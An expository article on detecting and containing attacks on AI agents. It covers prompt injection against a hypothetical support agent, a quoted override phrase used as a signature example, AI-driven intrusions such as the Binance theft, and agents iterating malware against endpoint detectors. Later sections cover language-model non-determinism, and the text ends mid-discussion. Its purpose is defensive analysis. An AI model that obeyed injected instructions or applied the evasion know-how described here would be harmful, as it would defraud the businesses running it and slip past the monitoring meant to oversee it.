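# Behaviour-based detection and autonomous containment of attacks on non-deterministic systems

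## What is being detected, and in what kind of system

Intrusion detection means finding attacks on computer systems by examining the records those systems keep. For most of its history, the systems were servers that ran the same programs every day, used by people with regular working habits. Companies now also run language models that read mail, query databases and pay out money, and such a system may take different steps each time it does the same job. Behaviour-based detection identifies attacks from what a system does, without needing to match them to earlier attacks. Containment then limits what a compromised system can reach or do, before anyone knows the cause or has repaired it. Containment is autonomous when software carries it out without a person approving the specific action.

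### Telemetry, alerts and three families of detection

Detection starts with telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity. A record might show when an account logged in, which program a laptop started, or what address a server sent data to. A detector is software that reads telemetry and raises an alert when the records meet some condition. An alert means only that something may be wrong. In many companies, an analyst then examines the surrounding records and decides whether an attack took place.

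Some detectors compare telemetry with signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from attacks that somebody has already analysed. A signature might be the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server that criminals have used. Checking signatures takes little computation, and a match shows which known attack the activity resembles. However, signatures can only detect attacks that somebody has seen before, or close variants of them.

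Other detectors measure how far behaviour deviates from a baseline, a statistical description of how a system behaves when it is not under attack. Suppose an accountant logs in from Lyon on weekdays and opens a few dozen files. At three o'clock one Sunday morning, the same account logs in from another country and downloads 40,000 files. This is an anomaly, behaviour that is improbable under the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. A thief may be using the account, or the accountant may be working abroad to meet a Monday deadline.

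A fixed rule is a condition that must hold on every run, such as requiring two approvals for any payment above a certain sum. People write these rules rather than deriving them from data. Checking them doesn't require a library of known attacks or a record of the system's usual behaviour, and an action that breaks a rule counts as a breach however often it has happened before. The weakness of this method is that people can only forbid what they have thought of.

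Measuring deviation goes back to mainframes. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring And Surveillance* (Anderson, 1980) reported on a study for a customer who collected audit trails weekly or monthly, alongside the ordinary accounting of computer use. Its chapter *Surveillance Subsystem Functional Description* describes how to extract the accounting records of everyone on a watch list, sort them by user and time, condense them into one record per job or session, and produce exception reports of "abnormal" use. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model generalised the idea so that it did not depend on the make of computer or the weakness an intruder exploits. The model keeps a statistical profile of each user and compares new audit records with it, assuming that an intruder will use the system abnormally. Much later work started from this model. In the 1990s researchers also began to compare running programs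 with written specifications of permitted behaviour, an ancestor of today's rule checking.

Current products tend to combine these methods. Endpoint detection software runs on each laptop and server, records the programs that start there and the files and connections they open, and checks for both signatures and suspicious sequences. User and entity behaviour analytics, the closest descendant of Anderson's exception reports, builds a baseline for each account and each "entity" (a device or service) and scores departures from it. Central log analysis, which vendors sell as security information and event management, gathers telemetry from the whole organisation in one store, so an analyst can write a rule that links a login in one system to a payment in another.

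### Agents and the text they read

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. The model receives the goal and a description of the available tools, then produces a tool call, which is one action on the outside world, such as a database query or an email. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) uses much the same definition, and adds that an agent updates its state or memory from the outcomes of earlier actions. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's actions in one session.

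An imaginary online shop has a customer-support agent that handles 10,000 sessions a day, one for each ticket. The agent has four tools: read ticket, look up order, issue refund and send email. When a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid, the agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, refunds $40 and sends an email to confirm the refund, which makes a trace of four tool calls. The same complaint from another customer may produce a different trace, because the agent may look up the order twice or email to ask for a photograph before issuing a refund. Reading a ticket and looking up an order only fetch information. A refund moves money and an email sends text outside the company, and mistakes with either are hard to undo.

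An outsider can attack the system through a ticket, because customers write the tickets and the model receives them in the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a customer could add a line beneath a question about a late delivery, telling the model to end its reply with a rhyme about kettles. If the model complies, the customer has changed what the shop's software does without using a password or malware. The rhyme is harmless, but a stranger could use the same method to steal money by telling the model to refund an order they never placed.

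*사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), by a South Korean lawyer, describes an attack on an office AI assistant. The assistant is summarising a document from a business partner, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction as if it were part of the job. The damage grows with the number of systems the company has connected to the assistant, since an error in a payment system has very different consequences from an error in a written answer.

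Another difficulty, according to Hossain and colleagues, is that injected text can change an agent's goal, and with it the plan and the choice of tools, but the effects may not show until many actions later. Their review covers 85 papers on the security of such agents, from 2023 to 2025. Work on attacks outnumbers work on defences by 3.9 to 1. About two thirds of the papers concern weaknesses in how an agent takes in its input, such as prompt injection. Only 4.7% concern the agent's actions, such as the misuse of tools, so there is little research to guide people who monitor tool calls.

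All three families of detection can still apply to the support agent. A signature might be the phrase "ignore your previous instructions" in a ticket. A baseline might show that the agent looks up an order before nearly every refund, so a refund without a lookup is an anomaly. A fixed rule might cap each refund at what the customer paid for the order. The kettle rhyme would pass all these checks because the tool calls come in their usual order and only the wording of the email is odd. Detection depends on which parts of the trace someone chose to record and compare.

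### Counting the errors

Buyers of detection software often confuse two measures of its errors. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. To get from one to the other it takes the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and the number of attacks that occur. If *N* sessions contain *A* attacks, a detector with detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f* has, on average,

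precision = *dA* / (*dA* + *f*(*N* − *A*)).

Suppose that 10 of the support agent's 10,000 daily sessions contain a malicious injection, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, since 1% of the 9,990 harmless sessions are flagged. Precision is then 9 out of 109, or about 8%, so an analyst finds about one attack for every twelve alerts opened. The vendor could truthfully advertise the 1% rate, and a buyer could easily take it to mean that 99% of alerts are correct. If software automatically ended every flagged session, it would cut off about 100 innocent customers a day.

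### AI as the attacker and AI as the target

Public discussion of AI and security often conflates two situations that call for different telemetry. In one, an attacker may use an AI system against ordinary infrastructure, such as websites, cloud accounts and laptops. 이 cites a case that Google published in September 2026, in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a large theft of credentials in under six hours. In October a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, according to Forbes BiH's *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026). AI changes the speed and variety of such attacks, but the systems under attack can be entirely conventional.

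The situation is different when an organisation's own AI system goes wrong, either because an attacker has hijacked it or because it misbehaves with no attacker involved. The account is genuine, the organisation granted the permissions itself, and the login succeeds as it should. 이 concludes that checking who has connected is not enough, because valid authentication does not guarantee legitimate work. A person or software also has to judge the work. The two situations can coincide if an attacker's agent hijacks an organisation's agent.

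The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 shows how easily people mix them up. Hackers took about $6.34 billion in digital assets. The next day, Sinkewicz's *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026) relayed a warning that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. The same day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence that the attackers had used AI. On 2 November, 이 conceded that nobody had confirmed the use of AI, but guessed from the exchange's reputation as one of the best in the world that the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools.

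According to Binance's initial report of 3 November, as retold in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the campaign began in June. An engineer on the wallet infrastructure team went looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a Mac program for installing other software. Binance's security team detected the anomaly, replaced the laptop and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues. In September they approached a different engineer with a fake job offer. After a video interview, the engineer downloaded a coding exercise containing malware onto a work computer.

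On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. On one of them, which belonged to the engineer from June, they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs, on Binance's systems. Nine days later they deployed a container, ran a script and reached the service that signs wallet transactions. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, from the first hours after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attackers did not need one because Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals.

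In the last stage, about 233 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, according to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026). Binance halted withdrawals, but the attackers had also given their own program partial rights over an Ethereum wallet, and the halt did not affect those rights. Binance revoked them at 00:10 UTC, about four hours after the XRP transfers. It froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

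Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the attack was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI. The poisoned package manager, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and over-broad deployment permission were old methods, he said, and "None of it required a model." Segal said security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with models, but few have asked what hackers can do with the AI tools that companies run for themselves.

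The argument is convincing about the disclosed steps, but it does not show that the attackers worked without AI, since they may well have used a model to create the fake recruiter even though they did not need one. iProUP's *Binance alerta por los hackeos con IA* summarises a later interview in which Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, warned that attackers can use generative tools to create convincing recruiters and whole companies. It is harder to judge how significant the novelty is because, as Mynavi News points out, Binance has not disclosed which function of the internal tool the attackers abused. They may have injected instructions into an agent, in which case the evidence would be in the agent's trace. Or they may have used the first victim's account to ask a search assistant who had access to what, in which case defenders would have needed to compare the account's activity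 with its baseline. Binance's findings were still preliminary in late November, and three outside firms were reviewing its security.

Binance has rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) lists expanded AI-based behavioural anomaly detection among the other repairs. Segal advised engineers to run unvetted code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards, which protects them whether or not anyone notices an attack.

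The endpoint protection on the engineer's work computer missed the malware in September. Binance called it "zero-day" malware, borrowing a term for software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Vulnerability analyst Will Dormann, quoted by Help Net Security, rejected the phrase, saying that employees had run malware and the product Binance relied on had failed to detect it.

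## Signatures and why they miss AI-driven attacks

In practice, a signature is a test that software can run on one record, or a short series of records, without knowing how the system usually behaves. It works only if a later attacker leaves the same recognisable feature in the telemetry as an earlier one.

### What a signature matches

The narrowest kind of signature is a file hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and changing a single character produces an unrelated number. Two different files practically never share a hash, so a match means the file is identical to one an analyst has already judged malicious. An attacker can avoid a match by adding one space to the file.

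Signatures for network addresses and domain names are lists of servers that criminals have used, and the detector compares each connection with the list. Byte patterns are looser because they match a stretch of code inside a file, whatever surrounds it. An analyst chooses code that a family of malware needs and searches files for it. With YARA, a common language for writing such tests, the analyst can require several patterns, such as any two of three strings in a file below a certain size. Text patterns do the same for ordinary writing, as when a mail filter searches for a phrase from a known fraud. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also count rules tied to the known habits of particular attackers as signatures.

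Because matching takes little computation, a company can run it on every event. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes two weeks of telemetry from the security company's customers, a total of 11.8 trillion events. Several layers of filtering reduced these to 81,573 serious alerts. Simple indicator matching came first, followed by statistical models that need more computation.

Signatures tend to have high precision and a low detection rate. Suppose 3 of the 10 injections the support agent receives each day contain the phrase "ignore your previous instructions", and one harmless customer a day quotes the phrase after reading about it in the news. A signature for the phrase raises four alerts a day and misses seven of the ten attacks. Three of the four alerts are correct, which is a precision of 75%, compared with about 8% for the detector with the 1% false-positive rate.

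### Bianco's ranking

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco introduced the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks indicators (the traces that point to an attack) by how much trouble attackers have when defenders block them.

| Indicator | What the attacker must do once defenders block it | Bianco's label |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Alter one byte of the file | Trivial |
| Network address | Move to another server or relay | Easy |
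| Domain name | Register another name and set it up | Simple |
| Network and host artefacts, such as an odd file name | Work out which trace gave the tool away, then change the tool | Annoying |
| Tools | Find, write or learn a replacement | Challenging |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a different way of working | Tough |

The last row covers an attacker's methods, such as collecting saved passwords on one machine and trying them on the next. Most of the effort in the table is hours of skilled work. A language model can now do much of that work, so the difference in difficulty between "trivial" and "challenging" may be smaller than it was in 2013.

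### The case against signatures

The argument against relying on signatures has four premises. Signatures match only attacks that somebody has already seen and shared. AI makes it easy to produce new variants. When the target is itself a language model, the attack is ordinary prose, which an attacker can reword endlessly. And many intruders don't need malware, because they log in with valid credentials and use the tools they find. If all of this is true, signatures will catch a shrinking share of attacks.

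That signatures match only what somebody has seen is true by definition, but how much it matters depends on timing. Let *T* be the time from an attacker's first use of an indicator until defenders have a signature for it, and *L* the time for which the attacker keeps using it. If the attacker uses it at a steady rate, then

share of uses covered = max(0, 1 − *T*/*L*).

Suppose defenders need one day to produce a signature for a criminal's server. The signature covers about 97% of the server's use if the criminal keeps it for 30 days, but none if the criminal changes servers every hour. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to shorten the useful life of signatures in this way, because an agent can vary its code and methods from one target to the next. They contrast this with Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three older espionage and sabotage programs that investigators could connect through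 their shared code.

### How cheap variation has become

Malware that alters its own code with each infection is older than language models, but writing it used to take specialist skill. In June 2025 Google's threat analysts identified PROMPTFLUX, a Windows script that, while running, queries Google's Gemini model. One version prompts the model to rewrite the script's entire source code every hour to evade antivirus software. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX to support their prediction that malware will come to evade signatures by default.

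PROMPTFLUX is weak evidence for such a large prediction. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the developer had switched off the function that updates the script, and the malware could not yet compromise a device or a network. Each hourly rewrite also had to keep the same decoy program, Gemini access key and logic for regenerating itself. The script with the switched-off function logged the model's replies in a file with a fixed name. A signature could match any of these, at least until a rewrite disguised them.

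The Russian state group APT28 used Google's other main example, PROMPTSTEAL, in real attacks against Ukraine. The malware queried an openly available model for Windows commands to collect documents and system information, then ran them. The commands could differ between machines, but the prompts were fixed and named the same folder for the collected material. Sophos concludes that examining the file became far less useful, while traffic to AI providers became one of the few reliable places to look. That traffic becomes a weaker clue as more ordinary office software connects to the same providers.

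More examples have appeared since then. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) covered Google's February report of malware that requested source code from Gemini while running. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described two programs used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which hide their malicious code among harmless filler that a model wrote. LONGSTREAM's filler checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, and CANFAIL contains comments explaining which blocks of code do nothing. An analyst could write a signature for either feature in minutes, but the attackers could remove that feature about as quickly.

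Sophos has the best evidence that malware is now easy to vary, though it draws a calmer conclusion from it. In May 2026 its analysts found a rogue device in a customer's network, where about a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it on virtual machines. One machine ran Sophos's endpoint protection, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third was an unprotected control. The agents produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 evasion techniques, and did in days what would have taken a human developer weeks. In their notes, the agents claimed almost universal success, but Sophos said the evidence did not fully support this. The operator, whom Sophos tracks as STAC6994, later stole data and deployed ransomware. Sophos found no sign of a model inside the finished malware, so monitoring for traffic to AI providers would not have detected it.

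Attackers can change network addresses just as easily. In the six-hour credential theft that Google reported in September, the agents rotated addresses without human help, and the traffic came from legitimate addresses in the victim's own cloud, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). At that point Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against a real target. Google's tone changed in November, when its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". A companion post, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. The post also promotes a Google security product.

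### Rewording an instruction

Prompt injection is even harder to match by pattern, because the malicious part is a request in plain language. If an instruction has six places where the attacker can choose among five equivalent phrases, it has 5⁶ = 15,625 versions. One pattern that lists the alternatives at each place could match them all, but the attacker can also reorder the sentences, translate them into another language or put them inside a story.

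There is little direct evidence from real attacks. Google describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses on a compromised system, and Gemini declined. The attacker then posed as a contestant in a capture-the-flag competition, where people practise hacking, and received useful help. A model's judgement is much more flexible than a list of phrases, so rewording that gets past the model should also get past the list. However, this is a single anecdote, and it concerns someone misusing a chatbot, not an injection into a company's agent. Google adds that the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant. If so, the text alone can't show whether they are part of an attack.

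An attack can be worded without limit, but the attacker can only use wordings that the model will follow and that lead to some action. Any instruction to take money from the shop has to end with the refund tool, so a defender who checks refunds doesn't need to guess how the instruction will be phrased.

### Valid accounts and ordinary tools

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers identified 13,873 actions and mapped them onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Of the accounts, 84.4% used the model to help evade defences and 64.7% to disguise files or information. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others. Use of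 one kind of valid account was three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole group.

These figures support the premises about variation and valid credentials. Most of the accounts were used to seek help with hiding, and the most dangerous ones were more likely to involve credentials that the target would accept as genuine. However, the data describe what people did with Claude, not what appeared in their victims' telemetry, so they cannot show how many of the attacks a signature would have caught.

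All 13,873 actions fitted categories already in the catalogue, but this is weak evidence that AI has brought nothing new. Anthropic chose these 832 accounts because it had enough detail to map them onto the catalogue, so the good fit is partly a result of the selection. The categories are also broad. "Obfuscated files or information" covers even disguises that nobody has invented yet, but a new disguise won't match an existing signature just because it falls into that category.

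The most serious case in the study is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. In 2025 the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, and the agent did 80–90% of the work. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, yet its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk actors. Many of its tools were open-source programs for testing security. It stood out because the agent chained the stages together and decided what to do next, but the catalogue has no entry for this behaviour. The number of techniques an attacker uses is also a weak indicator of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives an average of about 16 for the least skilled actors and 20 for the most skilled.

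Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because so much of the campaign ran through its own model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to divide the work among several providers, each of which would see only part of it. An attacker has already used Claude Code together with an OpenAI model against the Mexican government.

The security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion on 10 May 2026, which *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reconstructs. The intruder entered through a known flaw in marimo, a program for running Python code in a browser, and found two cloud credentials on the machine. It used them to fetch a key to another server, then copied an internal database from that server in under two minutes. The intrusion took about 69 minutes by Clark's timeline. After the initial break-in, the intruder relied on valid keys and ordinary administrators' tools, so a signature for those tools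 would constantly match harmless work.

The intruder also sent 12 cloud requests from 11 network addresses in 22 seconds by routing them through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on servers around the world. Bianco ranked addresses as easy to change, and a detector that counts requests per address would have counted at most two from any one of them. Blocking the whole address range would have cut off Cloudflare's innocent customers. But the intruder had only two stolen credentials, so a detector that counts requests per credential would have counted at least six for one of them.

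Clark concludes more broadly that signatures of known operators will quickly lose their value. A ready-made script leaves the same order of commands and the same typing errors on every target, whereas an agent composes its commands for each target. The reasoning is plausible, but one intrusion can't establish it. That would require comparing several intrusions by the same operator.

### What still catches AI intruders

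The security company Sophos argues that AI changes the speed of intrusions more than their fundamentals. Attackers still need a way in, and they still move between machines and send data out through channels that defenders can observe. Sophos regards GTG-1002 as an anomaly rather than the start of a trend. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a monitoring service run by a security training institute, makes a similar argument in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. It discusses the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the intruders were OpenAI's own test models, and calls the techniques mundane and the autonomy new. Defenders are already familiar with exposed credentials and unpatched flaws.

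McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, states Sophos's position: "The same signals catch human and AI intruders". McKerchar writes that the Hugging Face attack was loud and that existing detections caught it. This is correct but incomplete. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that those detections included a language model that sorted through security telemetry, and that correlating several signals, rather than matching fixed patterns alone, revealed the compromise.

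McKerchar also doubts that AI can easily learn to avoid detection, because there is no public collection of stealth methods to train on and training on coding tasks doesn't reward a model for this. But the STAC6994 operation, which McKerchar mentions in the same article, comes close to supplying that reward. Its agents changed the malware, checked whether a detector caught it and used the result in the next attempt. They were working on files, and hiding an intruder's behaviour inside a network is harder, so McKerchar may still be right about that.

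A larger problem with the evidence is that the use of AI is often invisible in telemetry, as Sophos acknowledges. Sophos learned about STAC6994's agents only because the attacker left the development framework on a device that Sophos could examine. A company that can't tell which intruders used AI can't compare its detection rates for them and for other intruders. Undetected attacks are also missing from everyone's figures. The claim that familiar signals catch AI intruders is therefore well supported only for the intruders who were caught, and nobody knows how many were missed.

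Even so, Sophos has the stronger argument about what an attacker cannot avoid. An attacker who wants to steal a database has to read it and get the data out, and no amount of rewriting removes those steps. The two sides also differ more in tone than in advice. McKerchar is referring to signals such as the reuse of stolen credentials, which is near the top of Bianco's ranking, while the critics' best evidence concerns files and addresses, which are at the bottom. Clark, who predicts the decline of signatures, recommends watching for what the attacker is trying to accomplish.

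### Rules for outcomes

The security company Elastic has built detection rules on this principle. It went through public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion and matched each stage to rules it already ships, with an emphasis on four outcomes:

- a server process starts a command shell or a download program;
- a process collects credentials from files or settings;
- someone uses those credentials in an unusual way;
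- a new program, or one connected to an AI tool, contacts an unusual destination.

Elastic advises customers to keep these rules on even for activity from an approved agent. One rule raises an alert when the same cloud access token is used from several addresses, which address rotation would cause. In this mapping exercise, Elastic did not run the rules on Hugging Face's telemetry. It does not claim complete coverage or protection against agents designed to evade the rules.

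An outcome rule is often just a signature of behaviour. For example, "a coding assistant opens the file that holds cloud passwords" is a fixed pattern taken from known attacks, and software can check it without knowing anything else about the machine. It lasts longer than a file hash because the attacker can't easily avoid the step it describes. But a rule that looks for something "unusual" or "new" also needs a baseline. To decide whether a destination is unusual, the detector needs at least a simple history of where the machine normally connects.

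Signatures, fixed rules and baselines differ in where the condition for an alert comes from. Suppose an injection makes the shop's support agent look up one customer's order and email the details to somebody else. An engineer who studies the incident could write an alert for that sequence of tool calls, which would be a signature of behaviour and would catch the attack however the injection was worded. If the engineer derived the same alert from the shop's policy that the agent may write only to the customer who opened the ticket, it would be a fixed rule. Software could also flag the email because hardly any of last month's sessions contained one like it, which would be an anomaly under the baseline. All three alerts would fire on this session, but a signature goes out of date when attackers change their methods, a fixed rule when the shop changes its policy, and a baseline when the agent's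 ordinary behaviour drifts.

Broad outcome rules can cause false alarms on legitimate software, such as backup programs that read whole databases every night and deployment tools that routinely handle credentials. Elastic tells customers to tune the noisier rules according to which program started the activity and what the machine is for. This tuning requires local knowledge that hash matching does not.

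### Traits of an AI operator

Some traces suggest that the intruder is an AI agent, whatever its goal. Elastic, drawing on observations by Hugging Face's responders, lists actions repeated after they have succeeded, which can happen when several copies of an agent work in parallel or when one loses track of its context. Other traits are a skilled exploit followed by a malformed command, and a route that no person would choose, such as breaking into a production system to find the answers to a test. In May, Google attributed an attack script to a model partly because the script contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw it exploited.

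Clark found different signs in the Sysdig intrusion. The commands printed separators between results and cut long outputs short, which would make sense if a model with limited room for text had to read the output. The intruder also tried to copy a table without any evidence that it existed, as if guessing from similar databases. A stray comment in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands. Clark argues that a person might type such a comment, but not at sub-second speed from six addresses. The timeline shows a slower pace, with eight sessions in 113 seconds, or about one every 14 seconds on average. A person with prepared commands could manage that pace, though switching between addresses would need software.

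Each of these traits is weak evidence on its own. The support agent, for example, may look up the same order twice on an ordinary day. If 5% of harmless sessions contain a repeated lookup, an alert for repetition flags about 500 of them. Even if the alert also catches all 10 attacks, its precision is 10 out of 510, or about 2%.

Combining traits strengthens the evidence, but less than it might seem. Clark acknowledges that any one of the five formatting habits could occur in a well-written human script, and relies on finding all five together with the improvisation. The habits are unlikely to be independent, because a programmer who writes commands for another program to read has reason to adopt several of them at once. If each appeared in a tenth of human scripts, all five would therefore probably coincide more often than the one script in 100,000 expected if they were independent. The guess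 at a table that might not exist is better evidence, since a script written in advance would have little reason to contain it.

Elastic recommends using its list of traits to sort and connect alerts that the outcome rules have raised, not to justify blocking. Many of the traits would also be easy to remove. An attacker who has read Clark's article can instruct the agent to leave out comments and separators, which takes about as much effort as changing a network address.

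## Non-determinism: what varies between runs, and by how much

The shop's support agent may handle two identical complaints differently, as in the cracked kettle example. A detector that treated every difference as suspicious would raise many false alarms, so its designers need to know how much the agent's behaviour varies, and what stays the same, when nobody is attacking it.

A non-deterministic system can behave differently on different runs, even when the input is the same. Engineers usually test software by comparing its output with one correct answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued". Several responses to a query may be equally acceptable, and a single run may not show how the agent usually behaves.

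### Variation, drift and unpredictability

Let *P*ₜ(*τ* | *x*) be the probability that an agent produces trace *τ* when it receives input *x* at time *t*. The agent is deterministic if, for every input, a single trace has probability 1. Its runs vary if more than one trace has nonzero probability for the same input at the same time. The agent drifts if these probabilities change over time.

Variation between runs and drift can each occur without the other. If, week after week, 5% of sessions contain a repeated lookup, the agent varies but does not drift. If the share jumps to 30% one Monday, it has drifted. A deterministic agent can also drift, for example by sending one fixed reply about late parcels until Sunday and a different one from Monday.

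Published work often confuses variation with drift. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026), for example, measures how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same prompt repeatedly, which is variation. Drift usually has a cause that engineers can date, such as a new model version, so an engineer who mistakes ordinary variation for drift will search for an event that never happened.

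Unpredictability, by contrast, depends on what an observer knows. A deterministic program can be unpredictable to someone who cannot see its input. An observer who cannot reliably predict one coin toss can still predict that 10,000 tosses will give about 5,000 heads.

### Sampling the next token

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score *zᵢ* for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

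*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a simplified support agent with four possible next actions. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The chance of a lookup rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

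One different token can change the rest of the session, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If the different token is part of a tool call, the agent also gets a different result.

However, sampling doesn't by itself make an agent impossible to reproduce. The random numbers usually come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed, text and probabilities will write identical output, but it is hard to get exactly the same probabilities twice.

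### Variation at temperature zero

Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects how the server divides up its sums. The scores for one request therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is.

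These small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows a case in which "know" was more probable than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was more probable in another (46.65% to 46.64%). The software always chose the most probable token, so the two answers diverged from that point.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

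Yuan and colleagues tested four smaller models at temperature zero on 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, varied the most. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both figures fell to zero with 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. For a non-reasoning 8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 1.9 points with 16-bit arithmetic.

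The two groups explain the changing order of additions differently. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the timing of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and disputes it, pointing out that the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row on a busy parallel chip. In its view, the server is deterministic given all the requests it is handling, but each user sees only their own. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware and the batch size, so their measurements are compatible with either explanation.

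Nicholson's January 2026 study repeated each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small models, GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service and Llama 3.1 8B on a single local GPU. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama. At temperature 0.7 it was 0.99 for both, so nearly every run gave a different answer.

GPT-4o mini's score of 0.24 corresponds to about seven distinct answers in 30 runs. Nicholson interprets it as the model answering differently about a quarter of the time, but the score doesn't measure how often answers differ. Thirty identical answers would still score 1/30. If one answer appeared 24 times and six others once each, two runs picked at random would differ 37% of the time. If the seven answers were about equally common, two runs would differ 89% of the time.

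The Llama result is puzzling because the model processed one request at a time with fixed seeds, which rules out varying batch sizes as the cause. Another possible cause is that serving software can store calculations from one request and reuse them when the same text appears again, which can also change the rounding. Nicholson does not report whether this feature was on.

### Making inference reproducible

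Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer reproducible modes based on this work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests them against a stricter definition, which requires every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampling state to produce scores that are identical to the last bit. It varies the batch, splits long prompts into pieces of different sizes, reuses stored calculations, and compares text the model has just generated with the same text supplied as a prompt.

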